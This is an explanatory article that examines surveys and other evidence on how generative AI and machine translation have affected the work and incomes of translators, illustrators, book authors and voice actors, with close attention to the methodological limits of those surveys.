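# Generative AI and the incomes of translators, voice actors and book authors: what surveys and other evidence show

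## What did the Society of Authors' 2024 survey find, and what can such a survey show?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, came into wide public use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2023, unions, trade associations and universities have asked translators, voice actors and book authors whether they have lost work or income because of it. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, ran one much-quoted survey in January 2024.

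Most people in these occupations are freelancers. Agencies and publishers usually pay a translator by the word, and studios pay a voice actor by the session. A publisher pays a book author an advance before publication, and then royalties (a share of the income from sales) once these exceed the advance. AI therefore seldom causes any of them to lose a job in the ordinary sense. Instead, they lose income because they get fewer commissions, or the same commissions at a lower rate, and the client need not give a reason. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, therefore asks literary translators about pay rates and contract provisions in the surveys that PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing* draws on.

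Translators were competing with machines well before ChatGPT. Neural machine translation has been in wide commercial use since about 2016. Google Translate switched to a neural network that year and its quality rapidly improved, according to TNW's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). At the London Book Fair in March 2024, James Hadley, who teaches literary translation at Trinity College Dublin, explained how neural translation systems differ from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Publishers Weekly reported. A neural translation system takes in a text and returns a translation, while a large language model also takes instructions, so a user can ask for a translation in the style of Terry Pratchett. The difference matters when someone blames generative AI for a loss, because chatbots cannot explain a fall in translators' rates between 2016 and late 2022,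 and a client who stopped sending work in 2023 may have switched to either kind of system.

### What the respondents reported

The Society of Authors opened its survey to its 12,500 members and other authors, and 787 people answered. They included novelists, non-fiction writers, scriptwriters, poets, journalists, illustrators and translators, some well established and others early in their careers. The table gives the main results by occupation from the society's press release, which Theatre Full Stop published as *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*.

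| | Translators | Illustrators | Fiction writers | Non-fiction writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had already lost work due to generative AI | 36% | 26% | no figure | no figure |
| Income from their work had decreased in value because of it | 43% | 37% | no figure | no figure |
| Expected it to harm their future income | 77% | 78% | 65% | 57% |
| Had used it in their own work | 37% | 12% | 20% | 25% |
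| Had used it because a publisher or client asked | 8% | 5% | no figure | no figure |

The figures for lost work and reduced income are based on respondents' experience, while the much higher figures for future income are expectations. About twice as many translators expected AI to harm their future income as had already lost work. For writers, the release gives only expectations, so it cannot be used to show that novelists had lost income by January 2024. A later Cambridge survey of novelists took up that question. The release does not list voice actors among its occupations.

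The release also contains no amounts of money, so a translator who lost one small job counts the same as one who lost their main client. Income that has "decreased in value" could mean a lower rate per word, a lower yearly total or a general sense that clients now think less of the work. More translators reported reduced income (43%) than lost work (36%), so at least 7% of them reported a fall in income without having lost a commission. Lower rates would produce that pattern, for instance if clients had moved translators to post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft.

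The release also doesn't give the number of people behind each percentage. *GenAI in Literary Translation*, from the language-industry publication Slator, reports that 78 of the 787 respondents were translators, so the 36% of them who had lost work are about 28 people. Even if those 78 had been a random sample of all the society's translators, chance alone would mean the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 47%.

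### Who answered, and who did not

Nicola Solomon, then the society's chief executive, previewed the results at the London Book Fair. Solomon asked whether the respondents were deluded, in a panic stirred up by the *Daily Mail*, and answered, "Well, no, because we asked about what's happening now," according to Publishers Weekly. Solomon cited the figures for lost work as proof.

This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the whole survey as a collection of fears, because the survey did ask translators and illustrators about events that had already happened. But the reply does not apply to writers, for whom the society published no such figure. In the same talk, Solomon also cited the nearly nine in ten respondents who believed that generative AI would replace creative jobs, which is a forecast. Nor does the reply show whether the 787 respondents resembled the people who did not respond.

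The respondents were a self-selected sample because they chose to answer an open invitation, so the share of all translators who had lost work could be very different from the share of respondents who had. The real response rate is unknowable because non-members could answer too, but dividing 787 answers by 12,500 members gives about 6.3%. If translators replied at that rate, 63 out of every 1,000 answered, and the 36% of them who had lost work amount to about 23 people. The true share would then be 23 in 1,000, or about 2%, if none of the other 937 had lost work, and 960 in 1,000, or about 96%, if all of them had.

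Neither extreme is believable, but any figure between them depends on an assumption about the people who did not reply, and the survey contains no information about them. If they had lost work half as often as those who answered, the true share would be about 19%. Slator puts the number of translators in the society at more than 900. If 78 of 900 answered, the response rate would be nearly 9% and the bounds would be about 3% and 94%, which is still too wide a range to help much.

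The survey probably overstates the harm from AI, because someone who has just lost a client has more reason to fill in a union's questionnaire about AI than someone who has noticed no change. Translators who had already given up the profession were less likely to see the invitation, which biases the results in the other direction. The published results don't show how far the second effect offsets the first.

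### Whether AI was the cause

A respondent who ticks "lost work due to generative AI" is reporting both a loss and its cause. Freelancers can see the loss in their own accounts, but attributing it to AI is a judgement for which they may have little evidence. Clients sometimes say they are switching to AI, but often they just stop sending work, and the reason might be AI, a smaller budget, a cheaper translator or a new editor with other favourites. The release does not define "generative AI", and in January 2024 a translator might also have blamed it for work that had in fact gone to an ordinary neural translation system.

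The Australian Society of Authors asked a similar question and reported how many respondents were unsure. Only 6% said they had lost job opportunities to generative AI, up from 4% in its previous survey, while 47% said they had not and 47% did not know. The 6% covers creators of many kinds, so it does not contradict the 36% for British translators. The large unsure group suggests that many freelancers cannot tell why work does not come in. The British society published no such share, and its 36% may include both translators whose clients had openly switched to AI and translators who only suspected it.

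Even if respondents are right that AI took some of their work, counting them doesn't measure lost income, because a freelancer who loses one commission may fill the time with another. A survey of Britain's Association of Photographers drew about 600 answers from an estimated 3,000 members. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58% said they had lost work to generative AI, while respondents' income rose 10% on the year before. Income might still have risen more without AI, and an average can hide photographers who did badly.

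To measure the loss, a researcher needs to estimate what these people would have earned without generative AI. The usual way is to compare workers whom the technology affects heavily with similar workers whom it affects less. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, did this for illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises like Pokémon that AI images had flooded cut their uploads by more than other illustrators did. A slump that hit all illustrators equally could not produce that gap. The study counts uploads, not earnings, so it cannot give an income figure either. But its design addresses a problem that the Society of Authors' survey does not, because the society asked one group of people, once, for their own view of the cause.

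### How the figures changed in the retelling

The society's release was fairly careful about what respondents had reported, but many of those who repeated it were less careful. TNW rounded 36% up to "4 in 10" in its headline and added underneath that demand for human translators "is plummeting", which the survey did not measure. In the headline of *A Third of Translators & a Quarter of Illustrators*, 80 Level wrote that these people were losing "their jobs", although a freelancer can lose a commission and go on working. The Bookseller, the British book-trade magazine, called all 787 respondents members of the society. The most accurate headline was Literary Hub's *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work*, because the word "think" makes clear that the loss is what translators reported.

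The society loosened its own wording too. In a statement launching a campaign for human translators in June 2025, quoted by Slator, it described the 43% whose income from their work had "decreased in value" as "nearly half" who said AI "had decreased their income". TNW had used a similar phrase fourteen months earlier.

In 2026 the society and four other organisations, including the performers' union Equity and the Association of Illustrators, published *Brave New World?*, a report calling for stricter rules on AI. It compiles surveys from 2023 to 2025, as The Stage explains, though the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* describes the report as having surveyed some 10,000 creators itself. In Publishers Weekly's account, the 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators now "report cancelled or redirected commissions". That is more specific than lost work, because a cancelled commission is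 one the freelancer already had. The 2024 release doesn't mention cancelled commissions.

The same article reports that a much larger share of authors, 86%, say AI has already reduced their earnings. This figure cannot come from the 2024 release, in which 86% were worried about imitation of their style and 86% were worried that AI devalues human work. It may come from a later Society of Authors survey, but neither Publishers Weekly nor Wiggin identifies one or says how many authors answered, so for now the figure is weak evidence. The society was later a partner in CREAATIF, a project on AI and creative work by the Alan Turing Institute, Queen Mary University of London and the Institute for the Future of Work. According to Queen Mary, the project included two online surveys between June and October 2024. The first drew 151 people from across the creative industries, too few to support firm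 conclusions about any one occupation.

The January 2024 figures were still in use on 23 November 2026, when the SmarterArticles blog post *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) cited them, correctly dated, as proof that British losses "are not conjecture". They cover roughly the first fourteen months after ChatGPT's release and cannot show what has happened since. The post also cited a 2025 survey by the Association of Illustrators, in which just over 32% of respondents had lost work to AI, with an average loss of £9,262 among those who reported one. A few lines later, the post described this as a third of illustrators with "five-figure losses", although the average has only four figures.

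### The Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey

By early November 2026 the Association of Illustrators had published a newer survey with better questions. The Beijing newspaper 新京报, drawing on The Bookseller, gives the results in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Of 549 illustrators, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. The survey also asked how the work had changed, and 62% said they had found AI-generated images in a client's brief or reference board, while 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw such images. In addition, 31% reported pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had clients who wanted the work sooner.

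Repeating a question allows a comparison over time, but this one needs care. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) describes the rise from 32% to 46% as an increase of 14%, when it is 14 percentage points. More importantly, the question as reported is whether an illustrator has ever lost work this way, so in a fixed group of people the share saying yes cannot fall if they answer truthfully. In such a group, the rise would mean that about one in five of those previously unaffected had lost work for the first time. Losses would be continuing, but not necessarily speeding up, because reaching 32% in the two years or so after ChatGPT's release implies a broadly similar yearly pace.

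The group of respondents was not fixed, either, because the Association of Illustrators' invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, was an open link that recipients could pass on to agents, teachers, graduates and "creative networks across the UK". The association opened the invitation with a list of harms, including reduced fees and imitation of style, and told readers it would use the answers in campaigning. It also asked to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected. The mix of people who respond to such a link can by itself change the headline figure. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. For the overall figure to be 46%, about 42% of respondents must have been in the marginalised group. If only a quarter had been, the overall figure would have been 42%.

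The association's other improvement was to ask how much money illustrators had lost. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put their loss over the past 12 months at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median estimate is therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. That doesn't show that losses shrank from the 2025 average of £9,262, because a few very large losses can raise an average far above the median. Even if every illustrator in the 46% had been able to give an estimate, those who lost £10,000 or more would be at most about 11% of all respondents.

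More than half of the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the same 12 months, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. According to 新京报, the association's report attributes this not only to AI but also to a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets. The survey asked illustrators separately about their total fall in income and the part they blame on AI, whereas the Society of Authors had asked about both in a single question.

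## Has machine translation cut translators' income?

Machine translation has cut the income of many translators who work for agencies and companies. Part of their work is now post-editing, for which agencies pay less per word, and since 2023 more of them have reported shrinking workloads than growing ones. It is much less clear how much the average translator has lost, or how much of the loss is due to generative AI rather than earlier neural translation systems. There is less evidence on literary translators.

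### How post-editing lowers pay

Translation agencies sell translations to companies and public bodies, and pass much of the work on to freelancers. An agency can machine-translate a text first, in which case it offers the freelancer a lower rate for correcting the draft, since correcting should take less time than translating. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), an annual survey backed by industry associations and the European Commission, freelancers reported that clients, mostly agencies, had already machine-translated 24% of their projects. Freelancers may also get fewer texts, because some of the agencies' clients now use machine translation themselves and order less.

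In mid-2024, Girletti and Lefer asked freelancers in Belgium what their clients paid (*Lost in compensation*, 2025). Agencies paid an average of €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, which is 40% less. The table applies those two rates to a job of 100,000 words, using assumed working speeds that keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Words | Words per hour | Hours | Income | Income per hour |
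|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | €10,000 | €50 |
| Post-editing, 30% faster | 100,000 | 650 | 154 | €6,000 | €39 |
| Post-editing, 67% faster | 100,000 | 833 | 120 | €6,000 | €50 |
| Post-editing, 67% faster, a fifth less work | 80,000 | 833 | 96 | €4,800 | €50 |

To keep earning €50 an hour, the translator has to post-edit about 1.67 times as fast as they used to translate. At the median rates of €0.09 and €0.05, they would have to work 1.8 times as fast. But working faster maintains only their hourly pay. The translator in the third row still earns €4,000 less from the same texts, and has 80 free hours in which to make up the difference. They can do that if there is enough work, but if clients are also sending less, a translator can keep the same hourly pay and still lose half their income.

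The 40% is the difference between two average agency rates, one for translation from 90 respondents and one for post-editing from only 40, so it is not necessarily the discount that any one translator faced. Both averages overstate what agencies paid, because agencies usually take a further discount for passages that resemble earlier translations. Respondents reported this discount in 72% of their translation arrangements and 81% of their post-editing arrangements.

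Few translators have switched entirely to post-editing. Respondents to a 2024 survey in the United Kingdom said it made up 23.5% of their work on average, according to *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026). Almost two-thirds put it at less than a quarter of their work, and close to a fifth at more than half. If 23.5% of a translator's words moved from translation to post-editing at the Belgian discount, and the total number of words stayed the same, income would fall by about 9%. If half the words moved, it would fall by 20%.

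The discount also depends on the client. Freelancers in Switzerland, who do more of their post-editing for direct clients, charged those clients about 94 Swiss francs an hour for it, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising a human translation. Belgian freelancers would also prefer to charge by the hour for post-editing, but they do most of it for agencies, which usually pay by the word. Many respondents to Girletti and Lefer's survey described agency rates as non-negotiable.

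Translators can also gain from the technology if it saves them time and the client still pays the full rate. In the 2025 European survey, 69% of freelancers used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58% a year earlier. ELIS Research found no direct correlation between this voluntary use and whether a freelancer's workload had grown or shrunk.

### What translators report

The European survey is the best source on the direction of the market because it has asked similar questions every year since 2013. Girletti and Lefer note that the 2024 edition, with 919 freelancers, was the first in which freelancers reported an overall decline in both workload and prices. The 2025 edition, with 654 freelancers, recorded a further decline. On a scale from −2 for a strong decrease to +2 for a strong increase, their answers about activity in 2024 averaged −0.31. This score could result if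 half of them reported a decrease, a fifth an increase and the rest no change. It measures how widespread the decline was and cannot be converted into a percentage of income.

In the same survey, 57% of freelancers said they earned enough from their freelance work, a slightly lower share than the year before. The share fell from 64% to 59% among men and from 57% to 56% among women. These declines seem small given that prices and workloads were both falling, but changes in who responded could hide a larger fall. The number of freelancers taking part had dropped by 29% in a year, and some of those missing may have left the profession because they no longer earned enough. Part-timers, who are probably less likely to live off their freelance income, also made up a smaller share of respondents than in 2024. Of the freelancers who did respond, 23% were considering giving up freelancing.

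ELIS Research warns that its data are "not objective and verifiable" and partly reflect the general mood. Another survey from 2024, by the European Language Council, had more positive results. About 70% of its 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and 35.5% reported less work, according to Girletti and Lefer. The two surveys conflict less than they appear to, because a market in which a third of translators have lost work and most of the others have noticed no change would also produce a negative score on the ELIS scale. But the Council's results do mean that falling rates were probably not typical in 2024.

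Girletti and Lefer asked respondents in Belgium and Switzerland how satisfied they were with their income as well as their rates. In Belgium, 49% of 133 respondents were dissatisfied with their income and 38% were satisfied, while in Switzerland 27% of 153 were dissatisfied and 60% were satisfied. Swiss freelancers had more experience and more direct clients, who pay better. They may also have been the ones who had managed to stay in business. When the roughly 106 dissatisfied respondents across both countries explained why, they mentioned low or diminishing income 38 times. A decline in workload, mostly due to AI, came up 21 times, about as often as irregular demand (22) and a lack of recognition for the profession (23).

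*Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) found that members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting who did more post-editing considered their pay less fair and felt they had less control over their work. The survey did not measure income. The researchers invited all 2,762 members in August and September 2024, received 495 responses and analysed 381. The correlation could arise because post-editing worsens a translator's position, or because translators whose position is already weak are the ones who accept it.

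Of the British respondents, 66% expected to stay in the profession for at least five years. Some of the others may have been planning to retire rather than leave because of AI, since the respondents' average age was 54 and 29% were 60 or older. Neither the amount of post-editing they did nor their opinion of it helped predict whether they intended to stay. In written comments, though, some said they were seriously considering leaving because AI had left them with too little work.

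In the most recent of these surveys, Quebec's professional association invited all its members, about 2,750 people, to take part in November and December 2025. The questionnaire was started by 499 members and finished by 175. Many respondents said they had lost work to AI-based tools, though others were unsure, and respondents generally agreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of these tools, 29.4% (58 people) were considering it, 17.8% were undecided and 52.8% were not considering it.

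The questionnaire took an estimated 45 minutes to complete. While 307 people answered the opening questions, only 197 reached the one about leaving, and translators who were worried about AI had more reason to keep going. Bowker and Rodrigues caution that freelancers may be especially exposed to AI and so especially motivated to respond, a concern they apply to all the surveys they compare, including their own. They add that their sample is small and that anyone who started the survey twice could have been counted twice. Translators who are thinking of leaving have also not necessarily lost income yet.

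Translators again reported a drop in the volume of work in two newer surveys that Bowker and Rodrigues mention, the 2026 edition of the European survey and a study of French freelancers by Girletti and Lefer. Some of the French translators remained moderately optimistic about their careers, while others objected to post-editing, especially when clients imposed it at lower rates.

### How much of this is due to generative AI?

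Before ChatGPT was released, 38% of respondents to a survey of French translators were dissatisfied with their situation, mainly because of low rates and a lack of work, as Bowker and Rodrigues report. The Société française des traducteurs (SFT), the French translators' union, ran the survey from 30 June to 18 July 2022, four months before the chatbot's release. SFT's *Rapport de l'enquête 2022 sur les pratiques professionnelles en traduction* (2022) reports 1,204 respondents, 776 of them from a membership list of 1,583. The response rate among members was 49%, far higher than in any of the later surveys.

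By comparison, about 37% of the Belgian and Swiss respondents combined were dissatisfied with their income in 2024. The two figures do not prove that nothing had changed, because the French respondents were in a different country and were rating their professional situation as a whole. But the figures do show that high dissatisfaction in 2024 is not by itself evidence of harm from generative AI.

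Post-editing was also well established by 2022. In the French survey, 37% of respondents offered it, while 57% refused it as uninteresting or badly paid. It made up about 20% of the business of those who offered it, or roughly 7% across all respondents. The British average of 23.5% two years later suggests rapid growth, although some of the gap may reflect differences between the countries.

Belgian rates allow a longer comparison because the country's translators' association collected them in 2018. Agencies paid about €0.10 a word for translation in both 2018 and 2024, so that rate lost value only through inflation. Direct clients' rates fell slightly, from €0.13 to €0.12. Translators lose more when an agency reclassifies a job as post-editing and pays €0.06 a word. Agencies were already using post-editing before ChatGPT, which was released between the two Belgian surveys.

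The timing gives some support to the idea that generative AI made matters worse. Neural systems had been in commercial use for about six years when ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2022* (2022) included a chapter titled "Confidence restored". Freelancers first reported an overall fall in workload and prices for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. If neural translation alone were responsible, the decline would probably have started earlier. However, 2022 was a year of recovery from the pandemic, and neural systems kept improving and spreading afterwards.

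The tools agencies used also suggest a mix of causes. In the 2025 survey, agencies reported using machine translation in 50% of their projects, up ten percentage points in a year, and AI in 34%. DeepL, a dedicated translation service, was still the most popular machine translation tool, while general-purpose language models were catching up with Google Translate. Much of the text that freelancers post-edited in 2024 therefore probably came from dedicated systems, though general-purpose models were already widely used. Publicity about AI may also have contributed, if it persuaded clients that they no longer needed to pay for a translator.

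None of the translator surveys can settle the question. The Quebec questionnaire defined "AI-based translation tools" to include both kinds of system, and most of its questions did not distinguish between them. The 29.4% figure therefore covers machine translation as a whole.

### What agencies and employers report

Half of the 179 language companies in the 2025 European survey said their revenue had fallen in 2024, by an average of 19%. Another 18% reported growth, averaging 16%. If revenue at the remaining companies was flat, revenue fell by about 7% per company on average. Most of the companies were small, and other market research found that larger ones did better.

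When asked for the cause, 77% of the companies chose structural changes in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology and its effect on what clients buy. Only 9% chose outside factors such as the economy. These answers are opinions, and a company that is losing customers may prefer to blame technology. But they match what freelancers say, and they come from the businesses that set many freelancers' rates.

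According to the companies' accounts, their gross margin on translation (the share of the price left after paying for the work itself) held steady at 38% while prices fell. The cost of the work must therefore have fallen roughly in line with prices. Lower freelance rates or a switch from translation to post-editing could explain this. Either way, agencies seem to have passed much of the fall in prices on to the people doing the work.

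Other answers fit less well with the idea that machines are simply replacing translators. Post-editing grew by seven percentage points to 27% of the companies' revenue, but translation without a machine's draft also grew, by five points to 37%, while the share from other services fell. The companies also passed a slightly larger share of their work to freelancers than before. Freelancers may still have had less work, because the total was shrinking, but the companies were evidently not cutting freelancers first to protect their own staff, since 39% had reduced staff and only 11% had added any.

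Salaried translators also face cuts in the public sector. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, a major employer of translators, has announced that it will shrink its workforce by 25% by 2030, which they see as another threat to the profession's future. The announcement is stronger evidence of falling demand for staff translators than a survey of their worries would be, but it is weaker evidence about freelance income. It concerns future posts, and with fewer staff the bureau might either send more work to freelancers or rely on machines.

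### Commercial and literary translation

Nearly all of this evidence concerns commercial translation, such as contracts, medical documents, product manuals and marketing. In the French survey, translators received on average about three-quarters of their turnover from agencies and direct clients outside publishing. The Belgian and Swiss respondents most often specialised in law and medicine. But the 36% and 43% figures come from the Society of Authors, a union that represents literary translators, so they should not be combined with the others into one estimate for the profession.

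Results vary within commercial translation. Among freelancers in the 2025 European survey, legal and financial translation had some of the worst results for 2024, while marketing, education, and art and culture did better than average. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the 2026 edition recorded an increase in business in entertainment, arts and culture. This is evidence against a uniform decline, but it does not show that literary translators are doing well, because those categories include much more than books.

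Literary translators may be losing income from commercial work even where publishers still commission them. In the French survey, about 22% of respondents earned something from publishers or other clients who pay royalties, but only 7% of all respondents earned all their turnover that way. The other 15% also earned money from agencies, companies or other clients. A translator in that group who lost an agency client to machine translation could truthfully tell a writers' union that AI had reduced their income, even if they had lost no book commissions.

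Such a loss would matter because literary translation seldom pays well. In a 2018 study of Finnish translators by Ruokonen and Mäkisalo, which Girletti and Lefer summarise, literary translators reported lower incomes than business and audiovisual translators. Those who rely on commercial jobs to supplement their book work might not be able to afford to keep translating books if agency work fell.

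## Are voice actors losing work to synthetic voices?

A client who switches to a synthetic voice may not need a voice actor at all, whereas agencies that adopt machine translation usually still need someone to correct the draft. A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech, either generic or cloned from recordings of a particular person. In early 2026 about one in five respondents to an American survey said they had knowingly lost work to a synthetic voice. Such losses almost certainly happen, but it is uncertain how common they are among voice actors in general, and nobody has a reliable figure for the lost income.

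### The American survey

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a non-profit advocacy group, reported in June 2025 that nearly 15% of voice actors in its survey that year said they had lost work to synthetic voices (NAVA, 2025). A year later the share was 21%, according to NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), a press release whose headline still gives the 2025 figure. NAVA finds respondents through social media, voice-over groups on Facebook and its own contact list. *The State of Voiceover 2024 Voiceover Survey* (2024) drew 1,798 responses, *The State of Voiceover 2025 Voiceover Survey* (2025) drew 1,305 and *The State of Voiceover 2026 Voiceover Survey* (2026) drew 1,379.

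If both samples were random, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a six-point rise. For a share p among n respondents, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This is 0.99 percentage points for 15% of 1,305 people and 1.10 points for 21% of 1,379. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.99² + 1.10², or about 1.48 points. The six-point rise is about four times as large, so with random samples the true rise would probably be between three and nine points.

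NAVA's samples were not random, though, and its recruitment changed between the two years. The contact list grew from around 3,000 to around 4,000 people, and the survey stayed open for a month in 2026, against 17 days in 2025. Even with no further loss of work, the share would have risen from 15% to 21% if affected actors had become 1.5 times as likely to respond as before, relative to everyone else. Growing alarm about AI could have that effect. NAVA collected no names, email addresses or IP addresses, so it has no easy way to check how many people responded in both years, or whether anyone responded twice.

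*The State of Voiceover 2022 Voiceover Survey* (2022), an early edition of NAVA's survey, describes its respondents as "a fairly representative sample of voice actors" because the results barely changed between the 250th response and the 1,291st. Stable results show that chance errors have become small, but the sample can still be biased. If 10% of all voice actors have lost work, and they are twice as likely to answer as the others, the survey will settle at about 18%, however many more people answer through the same channels.

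### What the question measures

In 2024 NAVA asked, "Have you ever knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice?" The 2026 release describes people who "have knowingly lost work", again without limiting the period, so the question probably still covered losses at any time, like the one for British illustrators. If the same actors had answered both surveys, a rise from 15% to 21% would mean that 6 of every 85 previously unaffected actors, or about 7%, had lost work for the first time.

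If losses had started at the end of 2022 and continued at a steady 7% a year, the share would have reached about 15% by February 2025, the figure NAVA reported. The two surveys are therefore consistent with a constant pace of loss. They would suggest an acceleration only if losses had begun earlier, which is possible because synthetic voices were on sale before ChatGPT.

Turnover in the profession also affects the results. Actors who have lost most of their work may leave and stop answering surveys, while newcomers have had less time to lose a job. Both effects lower the share who report ever having lost work, so that share could stay flat in some future year even if losses were continuing. Asking about losses over the past 12 months, as the survey of illustrators did, avoids much of this problem.

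The word "knowingly" also lowers the figure, because many clients never explain why they have stopped calling. Actors who hear a former client's new advertisement may not be able to tell whether a person read it. Australia's commercial radio industry adopted a code on AI disclosure in February 2026, but the code exempts advertisements, according to AAVA's *Generative-AI & the Australian Arts* (2026), a submission to the government by the Australian Association of Voice Actors.

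On the other hand, some of the 21% may have only weak evidence that they lost work to synthetic voices. In 2026 NAVA asked how respondents had found out, and its list of answers includes three situations. A client may have told the actor that a faster and cheaper synthetic voice was replacing them, which is strong evidence. The work may simply have stopped "with little-to-no notice", in which case the actor is guessing that AI was the cause. Or the actor may have heard a synthetic version of their own voice, which proves that a clone exists but not that its user would otherwise have hired them.

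NAVA could also examine whether lost jobs are linked to lower income, because a separate part of its 2024 questionnaire compared respondents' income in 2022 and 2023. If income fell more among respondents who had lost work to a synthetic voice than among the others, that would be better evidence of harm than either answer alone.

### Incomes in Britain

The British agency Voiceovers.co.uk surveys the voice actors who subscribe to its service about changes in their income, but doesn't ask whether AI caused them. The table compares its *State of the Industry Report 2024* (2025), based on a survey in December 2024, with its *State of the Industry Report 2025*.

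| Change in income over the past year | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly lower | 39% | 36% |
| Slightly lower | 36% | 29% |
| About the same | 11% | 10% |
| Higher | 13% | nearly 25% |

In both years, far more voice actors reported a fall in income than a rise, which is consistent with synthetic voices taking work. The improvement in 2025 is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because the technology did not get worse or more expensive that year. But the improvement may be small. The unrounded percentages in the 2024 report all match whole numbers of people out of 99, so the sample was probably 99. If about as many people answered in 2025, the drop in the share reporting lower incomes, from 76% to 65%, is within the range expected by chance, and the rise in the share reporting higher incomes is only just outside that range.

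The yearly comparison can also hide a large loss. An actor whose income fell by half in 2024 and then grew by a tenth in 2025 would count as a success in the second survey while earning 45% less than in 2023. Voice work also seems to support fewer people on its own. About 40% of respondents relied on it for more than 95% of their income in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Some respondents blamed other things as well as AI, including an oversupply of voice actors.

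A much larger British study suggests what those other causes might be. *Behind the Scenes* (Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports on a University of Glasgow survey of 2,469 actors and other audiovisual performers, carried out in February and March 2024. Those who spent most of their working time performing earned a median of £17,500 a year from it. About 69% of respondents thought initial fees were losing value, and 96% thought that buy-outs, contracts that pay a lump sum and no later royalties, were becoming more common. The researchers link the spread of buy-outs to streaming platforms and the decline of broadcast television. These pressures could reduce a voice actor's income even if no client used AI.

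The same study contains one clear report of a synthetic voice doing a person's job. A performer told the researchers that "AI did the voiceover" for a commercial after he was unavailable on a particular day. It is unclear who lost the work, because the client might otherwise have rescheduled him or hired someone else. A performer who would have been hired in his place would not have known about the lost fee and could not have reported it in a survey.

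The University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings, finds UofG survey* reports that 19% of performers had been asked for images or audio to make a digital lookalike or soundalike, and that 8% had been digitally copied in this way without their consent. These figures cover faces as well as voices, and performers who are copied without consent do not necessarily lose work.

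In a survey by the performers' union Equity, 93% of audio artists thought AI threatened employment in the performing arts, according to ArtsProfessional. Equity collected the answers from 430 members between November 2021 and January 2022, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Actors Act Against AI*. This often-quoted figure therefore measures concern about AI before ChatGPT's release, not work lost to synthetic voices.

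### Which jobs go first

Much of the reported loss is in routine work that most people would not think of as acting. The Australian association says AI has already taken many jobs in regional radio, internal corporate videos, e-learning and telephone on-hold messages, and is now taking work in expensive advertising for large brands. Equity named e-learning, automated phone menus and call-waiting messages as the work most at risk. Clients for these routine jobs mainly need clear speech, often in large quantities, and seldom need a voice that listeners recognise. The test recordings agencies use before producing a final advertisement share some of these features, although neither organisation lists them.

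Equity's audio official Liam Budd said this work can be a large part of a voice actor's income. The Australian association says many successful voice artists learned their craft by doing it. If that is right, some of the people harmed will be those who never become established. The surveys would largely miss them because they are unlikely to join an agency or a professional association.

The Australian submission gives no numbers for these losses. The association has also opened a questionnaire, *Voice Actors & AI* (2026), and tells respondents that their answers will help it inform the government of the industry's "specific needs and genuine concerns". That wording may attract people with a loss to report, as the illustrators' invitation may have done in Britain.

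Video games are a partial exception to the pattern, since they use character voices as well as routine narration. Whiting (2025), in *'I can't be friends with the machine'*, writes that generative AI has hit voice actors in games particularly hard, and mentions a union video in which the actor Thomas G. Burt describes its effect on his livelihood. Burt has said elsewhere that a client cancelled a contract and fed his recordings into an AI model, and that he lost 40% of his turnover that year. His account links a specific loss to a specific client, which a survey percentage cannot do, but it doesn't show how much voice actors lose on average. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, mentions several similar cases of unauthorised cloning and lost contracts in China.

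### The strike, the lawsuits and the protests over dubbing

Disputes are better evidence about consent and bargaining power than about income, because a well-organised group can strike over losses it expects, while scattered freelancers who have already lost work may have no employer to strike against.

PBS News reported that American video game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, suspended the strike in June 2025, and members ratified a new agreement the following month. Under the agreement, companies must obtain consent and disclose how they use a digital replica of a performer, and performers can suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Pay rose by 15.17% immediately, with a further 3% rise in each of the next three Novembers.

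The terms show that performers had enough bargaining power to win control over copies of their own voices. The pay rise covered work in general and was not compensation for lost jobs, so it can't be used to estimate how much income they had lost to AI. The strike also makes the income data harder to interpret, because members who refused work from the companies involved earned less in 2024 and 2025 for a reason other than being replaced by AI.

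Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, has called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). But a union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a freelancer who records training videos for any other company has to negotiate alone. Rules about replicas of an actor's voice also don't stop a client from using a generic synthetic voice instead.

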